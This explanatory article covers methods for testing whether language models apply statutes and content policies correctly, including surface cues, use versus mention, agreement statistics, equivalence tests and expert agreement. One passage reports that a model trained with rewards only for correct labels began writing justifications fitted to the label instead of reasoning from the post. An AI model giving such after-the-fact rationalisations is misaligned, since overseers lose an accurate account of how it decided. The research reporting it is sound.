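# Testing whether language models apply legal and policy definitions correctly

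## What is being tested when a model applies a rule to a text?

People now often give a language model a written rule and a text and ask whether the text falls under the rule. The rule may be a criminal statute, a clause in a platform's content policy, or a category in a codebook, the document in which researchers define the categories they want to count. The verdict is called a label, and the person or model that assigns it is called a coder.

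A model can return the right label for the wrong reason. Threats often contain violent words, so a model that reacts only to violent words will label many threats correctly without comparing them with any definition. Violent words are then a surface cue, a feature that predicts the label but is not what the rule is about. Much of the difficulty in testing is determining whether a model applied the definition or relied on such a cue.

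In the Meta paper *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) define the task formally. The prompt combines an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C. The model returns reasoning, a label (1 for a violation, 0 for none) and a probability that C violates P. The policy is an input, like the content, whereas an older classifier learned its category from thousands of labelled examples and had to be retrained if the category changed.

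That difference matters to platforms. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a practice in which a platform puts its guidelines in the model's prompt and changes enforcement by editing them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement and also using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and the company plans for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

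Legal researchers set models a similar task. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes experiments that turn a dispute over the meaning of a legal text into a yes-or-no question for the model. Social scientists use models to code news stories and party manifestos. A government agency that sorts complaints under statutory headings faces the same task.

Each of these users wants the model to apply a given definition, not its own idea of the term. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which collects data on protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, explicitly excludes them from its protest class. A model that relies on its general idea of a protest will label a rally for a president the same way in both projects, and so will be wrong in one of them. Halterman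 and Keith call this general idea the "background concept" and warn that a model may fall back on it even with the full codebook in the prompt. Researchers can check for this by altering the definition.

### A toy rule and three posts

This rule is short enough to apply by hand: "A post is a threat if it says the writer will physically injure an identifiable person; posts that quote a threat in order to report it are excluded." We can apply it to three posts.

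- **The exam post:** "This exam is going to kill me."
- **The back-door post:** "Dana, I know you lock up alone at six. Tomorrow I'll be at the back door, and you won't be walking home."
- **The police post:** "Last night he wrote to me, 'I'm going to break your legs, Priya.' I've sent it to the police."

The exam post is not a threat, because the writer does not announce an injury to anyone. The back-door post is a threat if "says" covers what a post plainly conveys as well as its literal words. The police post is not a threat, because its writer quotes a threat in order to report it.

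A word list used in place of the rule, flagging any post that contains "kill", "stab", "shoot" or "break your legs", would get all three posts wrong. It would flag the exam post and the police post, and miss the back-door post. Researchers had this problem long before language models. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard sentiment dictionary that counted "crude" as a negative word, which made oil companies' reports seem more negative whenever they mentioned crude oil.

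Real cases closely resemble the toy ones. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) gives "I am going to kill you for showing up late" as an example of words that are not a true threat. The defendant had sent hundreds of messages to a singer he had never met. Some mentioned death. In another, he only asked whether she had been in a white Jeep, which helped to suggest that he was watching her. In its *Iran protest slogan* decision, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's removal of a Facebook post containing the words "marg bar Khamenei". The phrase literally means "death to Khamenei" but is often used to mean "down with Khamenei".

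Judging the police post depends on the distinction philosophers draw between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can make this distinction in replies that repeat hateful or false claims in order to rebut them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked directly whether a reply was hateful or misinformation, it wrongly labeled fewer of them, about 9% and 10%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The broader weakness remains, though. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, which discusses Meta's 2026 plans, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, writing as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, say that AI systems still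 struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language.

### Elements, exceptions, thresholds and open texture

The toy rule has four elements, the conditions a text must meet to fall under it. The post must say that something will happen, the writer must be the one who will do it, the act must be physical injury, and the target must be an identifiable person. The exam post has a violent verb but lacks the other elements.

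An exception excludes texts that would otherwise qualify. The police post is a slightly awkward example because, on a strict reading, it already fails the elements. The person who wrote the post is not the person promising to break anyone's legs. A coder who takes "the writer" to mean the author of the quoted words needs the exception to exclude the post. Two coders can therefore agree on the label while reading the rule differently, and no one could tell this from the label alone.

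Thresholds set how much of something is enough. The toy rule states no minimum level of injury, so it is hard to tell whether it covers a promise to shove someone. Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy, by contrast, grades violence as high, mid or low in severity and forbids low-severity threats only against certain targets, such as children and private adults. It also lets people share threats in order to condemn them or raise awareness.

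Some elements lie outside the text. Meta's policy on veiled threats requires both a threat signal, such as knowledge of someone's daily commute, and a contextual signal, such as a report from the target. The back-door post supplies only the first, and a model that sees only the post cannot know whether Dana reported it. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a threat, the state must also show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. A model's verdict that a message reads as a threat therefore does not establish that its author committed a crime.

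Other words have no settled application to new cases. Friedrich Waismann wrote about the "open texture" of empirical concepts in 1945, and as *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) recounts, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law in 1961. Hart's standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. As *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI, summarises it, the rule clearly covers cars, its "core of settled meaning", but is doubtful for toy cars and bicycles, its "penumbra of doubt". Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* describes how Lon Fuller answered Hart in 1958 with a counterexample intended to show that a rule's wording alone never determines a legal outcome.

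In 1951, an English court had to decide whether a chicken coop was a vehicle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry, Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor, although the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tires. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of that Act, which aimed to protect road surfaces. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means in English but disagreed about how it applied in this statute, and the answer might have been different in a statute that taxed vehicles.

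The toy rule has open-textured terms too. "Identifiable" clearly covers Dana, but it is unclear whether it covers "whoever keeps parking in my space". *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that legislators deliberately use words like "reasonable" and "unconscionable" to leave discretion to courts, and argues that nobody can break such terms down into well-defined factors for a model to check. A model that labels the exam post a threat is wrong, but one that departs from the expected label on the parking post may have taken a defensible view.

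### Precision, recall and F1

To score a coder, researchers compare its labels with a gold standard, a set of reference labels that they treat as correct. Three figures usually summarise the comparison. Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly fall under the rule. Recall is the share of texts truly under the rule that the coder flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

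The table shows the word list applied to two invented collections of posts. In the easy one, most threats are blunt and most other posts contain no violent words. The hard one consists mainly of posts like the three above.

| | Easy collection (1,000 posts) | Hard collection (100 posts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Threats missed | 10 | 40 |
| Other posts flagged | 20 | 40 |
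| Other posts not flagged | 880 | 10 |
| Precision | 90/110 = 82% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 10/50 = 20% |
| F1 | 86% | 20% |

The word list, which is the same in both columns, correctly labels 97% of the posts in the easy collection. A high score thus shows that the coder does well on posts like those in the collection. If surface cues line up with the rule in those posts, the score doesn't show whether the coder applies the rule or follows the cues.

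Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A coder with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, where a plain average would give 55%. Posts that the coder correctly left alone don't affect F1, so a coder that flags every post in a collection that is half threats gets an F1 of 67%. In the tests by Gligorić and colleagues, one older fake-news classifier missed only 5% of the false claims but also flagged 98% of the replies rebutting them. It could barely tell the two apart, yet with one rebuttal for each false claim its F1 would be about 65%.

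The scores also depend on the operator's cut-off. In Liu and colleagues' setup, the model produces a probability, and the operator flags everything at or above a cut-off tuned on separate data to reach a target for precision or recall. This cut-off applies to the model's score and is separate from the severity thresholds in a policy. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

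### Consistency, reliability and validity

Consistency is whether a model gives the same label when it is given the same text and prompt again. Reliability is whether its labels match those of other coders, human or machine. Researchers often report reliability as kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Validity is whether the labels measure what the rule defines.

The word list shows how the first two can hold without the third. It gives the same answer every time, so it is perfectly consistent. A second program with the same list will agree with it on every post, so reliability between the two is also perfect. Yet both programs are wrong about all three toy posts. Human coders can make the same mistake if they all skim for violent words, and *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) makes the general point that coders can agree consistently on the wrong thing.

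A model's consistency with itself does not guarantee reliability. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five language models labeled lyrics over repeated rounds, and they consistently agreed less with each other than with themselves.

Reliability without validity is harder to spot because agreement with trained people looks like success. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) tested how well AMALIA, a Portuguese national model, labelled texts for the concept of "authority". AMALIA agreed with trained human annotators nearly as often as models eight to thirteen times larger did, with a gap of no more than six points. But the paper concludes that the way AMALIA produced its labels was far from the theory that defines the concept. This result covers one concept in one set of texts, so it shows that a model can be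 reliable without being valid, but not how often this happens.

The widest gap comes from *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026). A language model scored 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The people who wrote the submissions had also answered survey questions about these concerns. Five separate runs gave almost identical scores, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement. But the scores correlated only weakly with the matching survey answers, at 0.03 to 0.18. The score for rights correlated almost as well with the survey answer on explainability as with the one on rights.

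The wording is part of the explanation. The model was asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while survey respondents were asked how concerned they were. Almost everyone who brings up safety in a submission expresses concern about it, so the model's scores could not separate mild worry from strong. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina add that the survey is not the truth either, since organisations may have different aims when they answer a questionnaire and when they write for the public. Their result is best read as evidence that two procedures with the same name measured different things, which five matching runs could not have revealed.

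Validity also requires a definition. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a review of datasets labelled for negation in which a third had no annotation guidelines, so there was no written rule to check the labels against. Where a rule does exist, testers can ask the model for its reasons and see whether they fit. Chew and colleagues recommend this as a help to human reviewers but warn against treating the reasons as an account of how the model reached its label. Results from Liu and colleagues support the warning. When they trained a model with rewards only for the correct final label, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced justifications that fitted the label instead of reasoning from the post.

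## How is agreement between coders measured?

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. It can be high by chance when one label is rare. Two coders who each flag 1% of posts at random will agree on about 98% of them, because both leave almost every post unflagged.

Most other agreement statistics try to remove this effect. They estimate how often the coders would agree by chance, subtract that from the observed agreement, and rescale what is left:

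coefficient = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The statistics differ mainly in how they calculate Pe. In the table, p(c) is the share of all assigned labels that are c, and pA(c) and pB(c) are the shares for coders A and B separately. The coders assign n labels in total, n(c) of which are c, and choose from q possible labels.

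| Statistic | Expected by chance | Assumption about chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | Nothing | No agreement is due to chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Pe = Σ pA(c) × pB(c) | Each coder hands out labels at random, at that coder's own rates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pe = Σ p(c)² | All coders hand out labels at random, at one shared set of rates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | De = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (n(n − 1)) | Coders draw labels at random from the pool of labels actually given |
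| Gwet's AC1 | Pe = Σ p(c)(1 − p(c)) / (q − 1) | Coders guess only on hard texts, and then pick each label equally often |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders. Fleiss' kappa allows more, and its Po is the average share of coder pairs that agree, so if two of three coders flag a post, one pair in three agrees. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. With two labels and no missing data, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, but it has the practical advantage of also handling missing labels and ordered scales. On an ordered scale, alpha and the weighted versions of kappa and AC1 count close scores as partial agreement. With linear weights on a scale from 0 to 3, two scores one point apart count as two-thirds of a match.

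Kilem Gwet, the statistician who proposed AC1, assumed instead that coders know the answer for most texts and guess only on the rest. The formula estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread. If nearly all labels are "not a threat", it gives a low estimate of guessing, and therefore of agreement by luck.

### A worked example

Suppose coders A and B label 1,000 posts under the toy threat rule. Both flag 40, both pass 900, and each flags 30 that the other passes. They agree on 940 posts, so Po is 0.94.

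Each coder flags 70 posts, or 7%, and the two agree on 94% of posts. For Cohen's kappa, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.870, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.54. Fleiss' kappa is the same here because both coders flag at the same rate. For alpha, the observed disagreement is 0.06 and the expected disagreement is 0.130, so alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.130 = 0.54. For AC1, Pe is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.130, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.93.

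The gap between 0.54 and 0.93 comes entirely from the estimate of chance agreement, which is 0.87 for kappa and 0.13 for AC1. The next table adds two collections in which the coders also disagree on exactly 60 posts.

| | No shared flags | 7% flagged | 50% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 0 | 40 | 470 |
| Only A flags | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only B flags | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both pass | 940 | 900 | 470 |
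| Percent agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Share of A's flags that B also flagged | 0% | 57% | 94% |

When the coders flag half the posts, all the chance-corrected statistics are 0.88. Their values diverge as flagged posts become rarer. In the first column, the coders never flag the same post, yet AC1 is 0.94.

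Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa also differ slightly when one coder flags more often than the other. If A flags 100 posts and B flags 40 of those and no others, agreement is still 0.94 and Fleiss' kappa still 0.54, but Cohen's kappa rises to 0.55. Cohen's formula treats the difference in flagging rates as part of chance, although a researcher would want to detect a coder who flags too often.

### The base-rate effect and the dispute over kappa

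Kappa depends on the base rate even when the coders' skill doesn't change. If two coders each label 95% of threats and 95% of other posts correctly, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of posts in any collection. Their kappa is 0.81 when half the posts are threats, but 0.45 when 5% are.

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most items, a problem critics call the kappa paradox. For a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Feiyang Liu (2026) had two people score 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons on three scales. One scale measures how a speech treats social groups, and about 90% of speeches received its middle score. On that scale, the two people's weighted AC1 was 0.94, but their weighted kappa was 0.25. Liu had chosen kappa as the main statistic before coding began, with AC1 as a safeguard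 against the paradox, but afterwards made AC1 the main one.

The case for AC1 is that these two people gave the same score to most speeches, which a kappa of 0.25 obscures. But a low kappa is often correct when the base rate is low. In the example of the two 95% coders, when 5% of posts are threats, half of the posts each coder flags are false alarms, so a statistic meant to show whether coders can find threats should fall. AC1 can stay high even when a coder makes no distinctions at all. A program that gave every speech the middle score would get a weighted AC1 of about 0.95, but a kappa of zero, against a person who used that score for 90% of speeches.

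Skew also does not explain every low kappa in the thesis. On the scale for engaging with opposing arguments, the two people had a kappa of 0.05 and an AC1 of 0.48. One gave the top score to 47.5% of speeches and the other to 1%. The first person's scores were split almost evenly between top and bottom, so the two were not mostly agreeing on one dominant category. They read the rule differently. One credited any substantive engagement with an opposing view, while the other required an explicit rebuttal. Liu reaches the same conclusion and blames the wording of the codebook.

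For rules about rare things, such as most offences and most content policies, reporting AC1 alone is riskier than reporting kappa alone, because AC1 can stay high even when the coders don't agree on a single violation. Kappa alone is hard to compare between collections. The four counts behind them are more useful than either statistic, since a reader can use them to calculate every statistic here and the share of flags that the coders have in common. That share, which is 57% in the worked example, is also the F1 of one coder scored against the other when both flag equally often.

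### Why cut-offs are conventions

Researchers often describe agreement above 0.8 as good. The best-known scale comes from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect", though they said the divisions were arbitrary. On this scale, agreement in the worked example, with 60 disagreements in 1,000 posts, is "almost perfect" or "moderate" depending on how many threats the collection contains. The thesis uses the same labels for AC1, which makes its 0.94 for treatment of social groups "almost perfect". Landis and Koch made the scale for kappa, however, and the kappa for the same scores is only "fair".

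A cut-off also doesn't account for how serious the errors are or how hard the task is. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether an F1 of 0.6 is enough to replace human coders, and point out that there is no universal standard for deciding. People do not match the majority label perfectly either. A score of 0.6 might be poor on a task where trained people reach 0.9 but remarkable on one where they reach 0.5, so people and models should be measured on the same texts.

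### The model as one more coder

The most direct comparison ranks the model among human coders. *Can GPT-4 Support Analysis of Textual Data* (Savelka, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) is an early legal example. When lawyers argue about a phrase in a statute, such as "common business purpose", they look for sentences in past court opinions that explain it. GPT-4 rated 256 such sentences, covering five phrases, as having high, certain, potential or no value for explaining the phrase. It received nearly the same guidelines as the law students who had done the work before.

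Two legal scholars, who agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.79, produced the reference labels by consensus. Eleven students had alphas between 0.1 and 0.6 against those labels, and fell into two groups, one above 0.5 and the other below 0.4. GPT-4 reached 0.51, level with the better group. The comparison may slightly favour the students, because the scholars made the consensus in a second pass over material the students had already labelled.

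GPT-4's accuracy, the share of sentences on which it gave the consensus label, was only 46%. The consensus label was "potential value" for 160 of the 256 sentences, so a program that always gave that label would have had an accuracy of 62.5%. Accuracy would therefore rank this useless program above GPT-4. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would rank it below GPT-4, with a score below zero.

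GPT-4's agreement with the consensus depended heavily on the format of the prompt. Savelka and colleagues kept the guidelines the same but varied whether GPT-4 saw one sentence at a time or many, and whether it gave only a label or also its reasoning. The alpha against the consensus was 0.51 for single sentences with labels only, 0.44 for single sentences with explanations, 0.42 for batches with labels only and 0.19 for batches with short explanations. The alphas among the four versions ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. GPT-4 therefore matched the better students only in particular formats, and in the worst format it would have ranked well down in the weaker group.

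The team also used GPT-4's mistakes to revise the guidelines. GPT-4 chose "certain value" too often, and the definition covered even "modest or quite vague" conclusions about a phrase. Narrowing the definition raised accuracy from 46% to 55%, but alpha rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. The team tested the new wording on the same 256 sentences that had revealed the problem, so part of the gain might not carry over to new sentences.

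A later study, *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?*, suggests the same. In it, Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues (2025) had the open model Qwen 2.5 label more than 11,000 sentences from the same dataset using each version of the guidelines, with four labelled examples added. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, a third of the earlier gain, although the change of model may partly explain why the gain was smaller. They describe their 51% as equal to GPT-4's original accuracy, but 0.51 was GPT-4's alpha, and the two accuracies differ by five points. Such measures are easy to confuse when a paper reports five of them, all between 0 and 1.

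GPT-4's scores are now outdated, but the method is still in use. Its weakness is that it ranks a model among eleven students without reporting how uncertain that rank is. A model can place in the better group on 256 sentences by luck.

### Testing for equivalence

Showing that a model is as good as a person requires an equivalence test rather than an ordinary significance test. A significance test checks for a difference, and a study with few texts will often fail to find one even if it exists. In an equivalence test, the researcher must show that any difference is acceptably small. The researcher states the largest acceptable difference in advance, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. With too few texts, the interval is too wide to support the claim.

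Liu tested an ensemble of four models as a coder. Each model scored every speech five times, and the ensemble's score for a speech was the median of the four models' median scores. Liu then tested the AC1 between the ensemble and the lead human coder minus the AC1 between the two human coders, with a margin of ±0.10.

| Scale | Two humans, AC1 | Two humans, weighted kappa | Ensemble and lead coder, AC1 | Ensemble and second coder, AC1 |
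| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving reasons | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Treatment of social groups | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Opposing arguments | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The differences were −0.04, −0.05 and 0.00, and all three intervals lay inside the margin, the widest running from −0.064 to 0.058. The ensemble therefore met the stated rule for equivalence to a human coder on all three scales.

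The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because of the baseline. On the opposing arguments scale, the ensemble is equivalent to two people who disagreed about what the rule meant, and the thesis says that nobody should use the ensemble alone on that scale.

The verdict of equivalence also depends on which of the two human coders the ensemble has to match. The thesis's margin is two-sided on the grounds that a model that agrees with people much more than they agree with each other may be following some shortcut. When the ensemble is measured against the second coder, its difference on opposing arguments is 0.76 − 0.48 = 0.28, far outside the margin, and its difference on giving reasons is 0.09, at the very edge. Liu, the lead coder, had written the codebook and gives the plausible explanation that the second coder and the models both had only the written rules to go on.

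### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test to determine whether the model represents the group of human coders at least as well as a typical member does, after allowing for the model's lower cost. The test uses every human coder in turn. When the labels are categories, it works as follows.

1. At least three people label a random sample of texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are often enough.
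2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each text, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. These shares produce two rates. One is the share of texts on which the model matched the others at least as well as the person did. The other is the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both.
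4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's rate is reliably higher than the person's rate minus a margin, ε.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and adjusts the p-values for the number of tests. With three people, the threshold for a p-value drops from 0.05 to between 0.009 and 0.027, depending on its rank.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

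Suppose three trained coders label 100 posts, and the researcher sets the first coder aside. The model matches the other two better on 10 posts, the first coder matches them better on 8, and they tie on 82. Counting ties for both, the model's rate is 92% and the coder's is 90%. With a margin of 0.15, the model wins this comparison if its rate is reliably above 75%, which it is on 100 posts. To pass the test, the model must also win against one of the other two coders.

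The recommended margin (ε) is 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. It is largest for experts because their labor is the most expensive. This has an awkward consequence for legal work, since the test is most lenient when the people being replaced know the most. The result also depends heavily on the margin. With ε above 0.3, almost every model that Calderon and colleagues examined passed on almost every dataset, and with ε below 0.05 almost all of them failed. They say that researchers may choose and justify another value, and they list how serious mistakes would be among the considerations. The margin is therefore a convention too, but researchers have to state it and defend it for the task at hand.

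Ties cause a more serious problem when one label dominates. Suppose five of 100 posts are threats, three coders label every post correctly, and a model never flags anything. The model ties with each coder on 95 posts and loses on five, so its rate is 95% and each coder's is 100%. The gap of 0.05 is small enough for the model to pass at all three recommended margins, which means it qualifies to replace the three coders even though it cannot detect threats.

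Calderon and colleagues describe this flaw and correct for it by weighting each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The five threats together then count as much as the 95 other posts, and the model's rate falls to 50%, so it fails the test. Anyone who applies the test to a rare offence or policy violation needs this version.

Another restriction is that the same people must label the whole sample. On a large moderation project, each post may go to whichever three reviewers are free. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, for example,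 it may fall as low as 0.56.

This is a one-sided test, so a model that raises the panel's agreement passes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a two-sided test of whether mixed panels of humans and models agree to the same degree as all-human panels. A model can fail that test by agreeing too well. Omar and colleagues object that such a test would reject a model that captures the humans' shared judgement more reliably than a typical human does. That objection seems right for a rule with one intended answer. The case for the two-sided test is stronger for open-textured terms, because a model that always sides with the majority would make a question look settled when lawyers reasonably disagree about it.

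Omar and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, the pass rate was 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. Results depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed at labelling opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a hate-speech dataset. In a dataset on loneliness, the human coders had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with even the best model lowered it to 0.61. A model's pass on one task is therefore poor evidence that it will pass on another.

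Passing is not always meaningful, either. In simulations, a model that labels at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human alpha is under 0.2. A model can also pass when all the human coders are pooled but fail within a subgroup. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the pooled test, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx coders.

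### Errors that coders share

All of these procedures compare labels with other labels, not with the rule. Suppose three human coders skim for violent words and all flag the police post, which the toy rule excludes. In the Alternative Annotator Test, a model would match all three by making the same mistake and none by applying the exclusion. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories, a model that always returns the majority label gets the best possible score, and this is true even when the majority is wrong.

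Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human coders. How much this matters depends on how accurate the coders are. One of their datasets, of photographs of everyday objects, has correct answers that were established independently of the coders, and the coders were right 94% of the time. The test worked well on this dataset: eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the coders passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Statutes and content policies rarely come with correct answers that are independent of the people who label.

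Replacing the humans with a second model does not solve the problem, even if another company made it. In data that Calderon and colleagues analysed, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the original articles, and gave the top score 89% of the time. Among six models from four companies, only one gave the top score about that often. The others, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, gave it about 30% of the time. If two models each give a lower score to 70% of the summaries, they must both do so on at least 40% of them. The experts gave a lower score to only 11%, so on at least 29% of the summaries, both models gave a lower score where the experts gave the top one. The experts may not have been right every time, but two such models could often agree with each other while applying a standard that the experts did not share.

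Liu describes the agreement among the four models in the ensemble as convergence "across four independent providers". Two of the four are Claude models from Anthropic, so there are at most three providers, and companies that train on much the same public text are not fully independent. Liu also repeats the test with each model left out in turn, and the differences stay within the margin. This shows that no single model decided the result, but it would not reveal a tendency shared by all four, because leaving one out would then make no difference.

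## How far do legal experts agree with one another?

Comparing a model with a panel of lawyers is useful only if researchers know how well the lawyers agree among themselves. On hate-speech laws, the kappa between two people with legal training has ranged from 0.12 to 0.79. Much of that variation comes from differences in who the coders were, what they read and what they had to decide. Most of the coders in the studies below are law students or researchers, and only one study compares practising lawyers with each other.

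### Verdicts on hateful posts

The highest agreement figure comes from *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022). Public prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre judged 156 posts under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, which makes incitement to hatred an offence. Volunteers had invented the posts, because prosecutors would have to open an investigation into any real post they found punishable. The prosecutors relied on their own training. One group of laypeople received only the text of the statute, and another received a decision tree that split the offence into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the post incites violence.

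*Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) reports kappas of 0.79 for experts, 0.48 for laypeople with the staged questions and 0.31 for laypeople with the statute. It lists these beside F1 scores as "classification performance", so the two lay figures may show how well laypeople matched the experts rather than one another. On either reading, giving laypeople the statute did not make them label like prosecutors.

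Later papers quote much lower figures from the same project. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, cite kappas of 0.33 to 0.43 for the label "punishable". These figures are compatible with the 0.79 because they come from a different exercise. After the trial with prosecutors, Zufall and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 posts, most of them real, and had it labelled under the EU's minimum standard for hate-speech law. Two paid laypeople labelled the whole set using the decision tree, and one qualified lawyer labelled 101 of the posts the same way. The lower figures therefore measure agreement between the two laypeople and between the laypeople and the lawyer, not agreement between experts.

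The lower base rate of punishable posts probably reduced kappa as well. Under the EU standard, about 4% of the posts in the full dataset were punishable, compared with 13.5% of the invented posts.

The coders in this second exercise agreed more on the parts of the offence than on the verdict, with kappas of 0.52 to 0.70 for the target group and the conduct. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. That is doubtful, because under their scheme two coders who answered every question about a post the same way would automatically reach the same verdict. It seems more likely that small disagreements about several parts added up, and that the rarity of punishable posts lowered the kappa for the verdict further.

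Korre and colleagues found less agreement when they had three people decide whether each of 100 English-language tweets was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. The tweets came from a dataset of hate speech against immigrants and women. Coder A was a PhD candidate in criminal law, coder B was a master's student in criminology, and coder C had a master's degree in European law. The task took about ten hours, including three spent reading the laws.

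| Law | Kappa, A and B | Kappa, B and C | Kappa, A and C | Average kappa | Prosecutable according to all three | Prosecutable according to at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 4 tweets | 52 tweets |
| Italy | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 9 tweets | 42 tweets |
| UK | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 8 tweets | 41 tweets |

Under all three laws, the two coders trained in law agreed with each other less than coder C agreed with the criminology student, so the numbers don't support blaming the disagreement on that student.

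The base rate does not explain the low agreement under Greek law either. Across all 300 verdicts, the coders judged tweets prosecutable 25% of the time under Greek law and 25% of the time under Italian law. Yet they disagreed on 48 tweets under Greek law and 33 under Italian law. Italian law does not cover gender, which may have made many of the tweets about women easy to decide, although agreement under UK law was just as high.

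### Other legal tasks

Two experts can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) compared the reasoning of two specialists in human-rights law who had both worked at the European Court of Human Rights. The specialists read the facts of 40 of the Court's cases, predicted whether the state had violated each article the applicant relied on, and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. Their agreement on which words to highlight averaged a kappa of 0.24.

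That figure is not comparable with a kappa for verdicts. The facts of a case ran to about 2,800 words, and one specialist highlighted 485 of them on average while the other highlighted 373. The two counted as disagreeing if they relied on the same event but highlighted different sentences about it.

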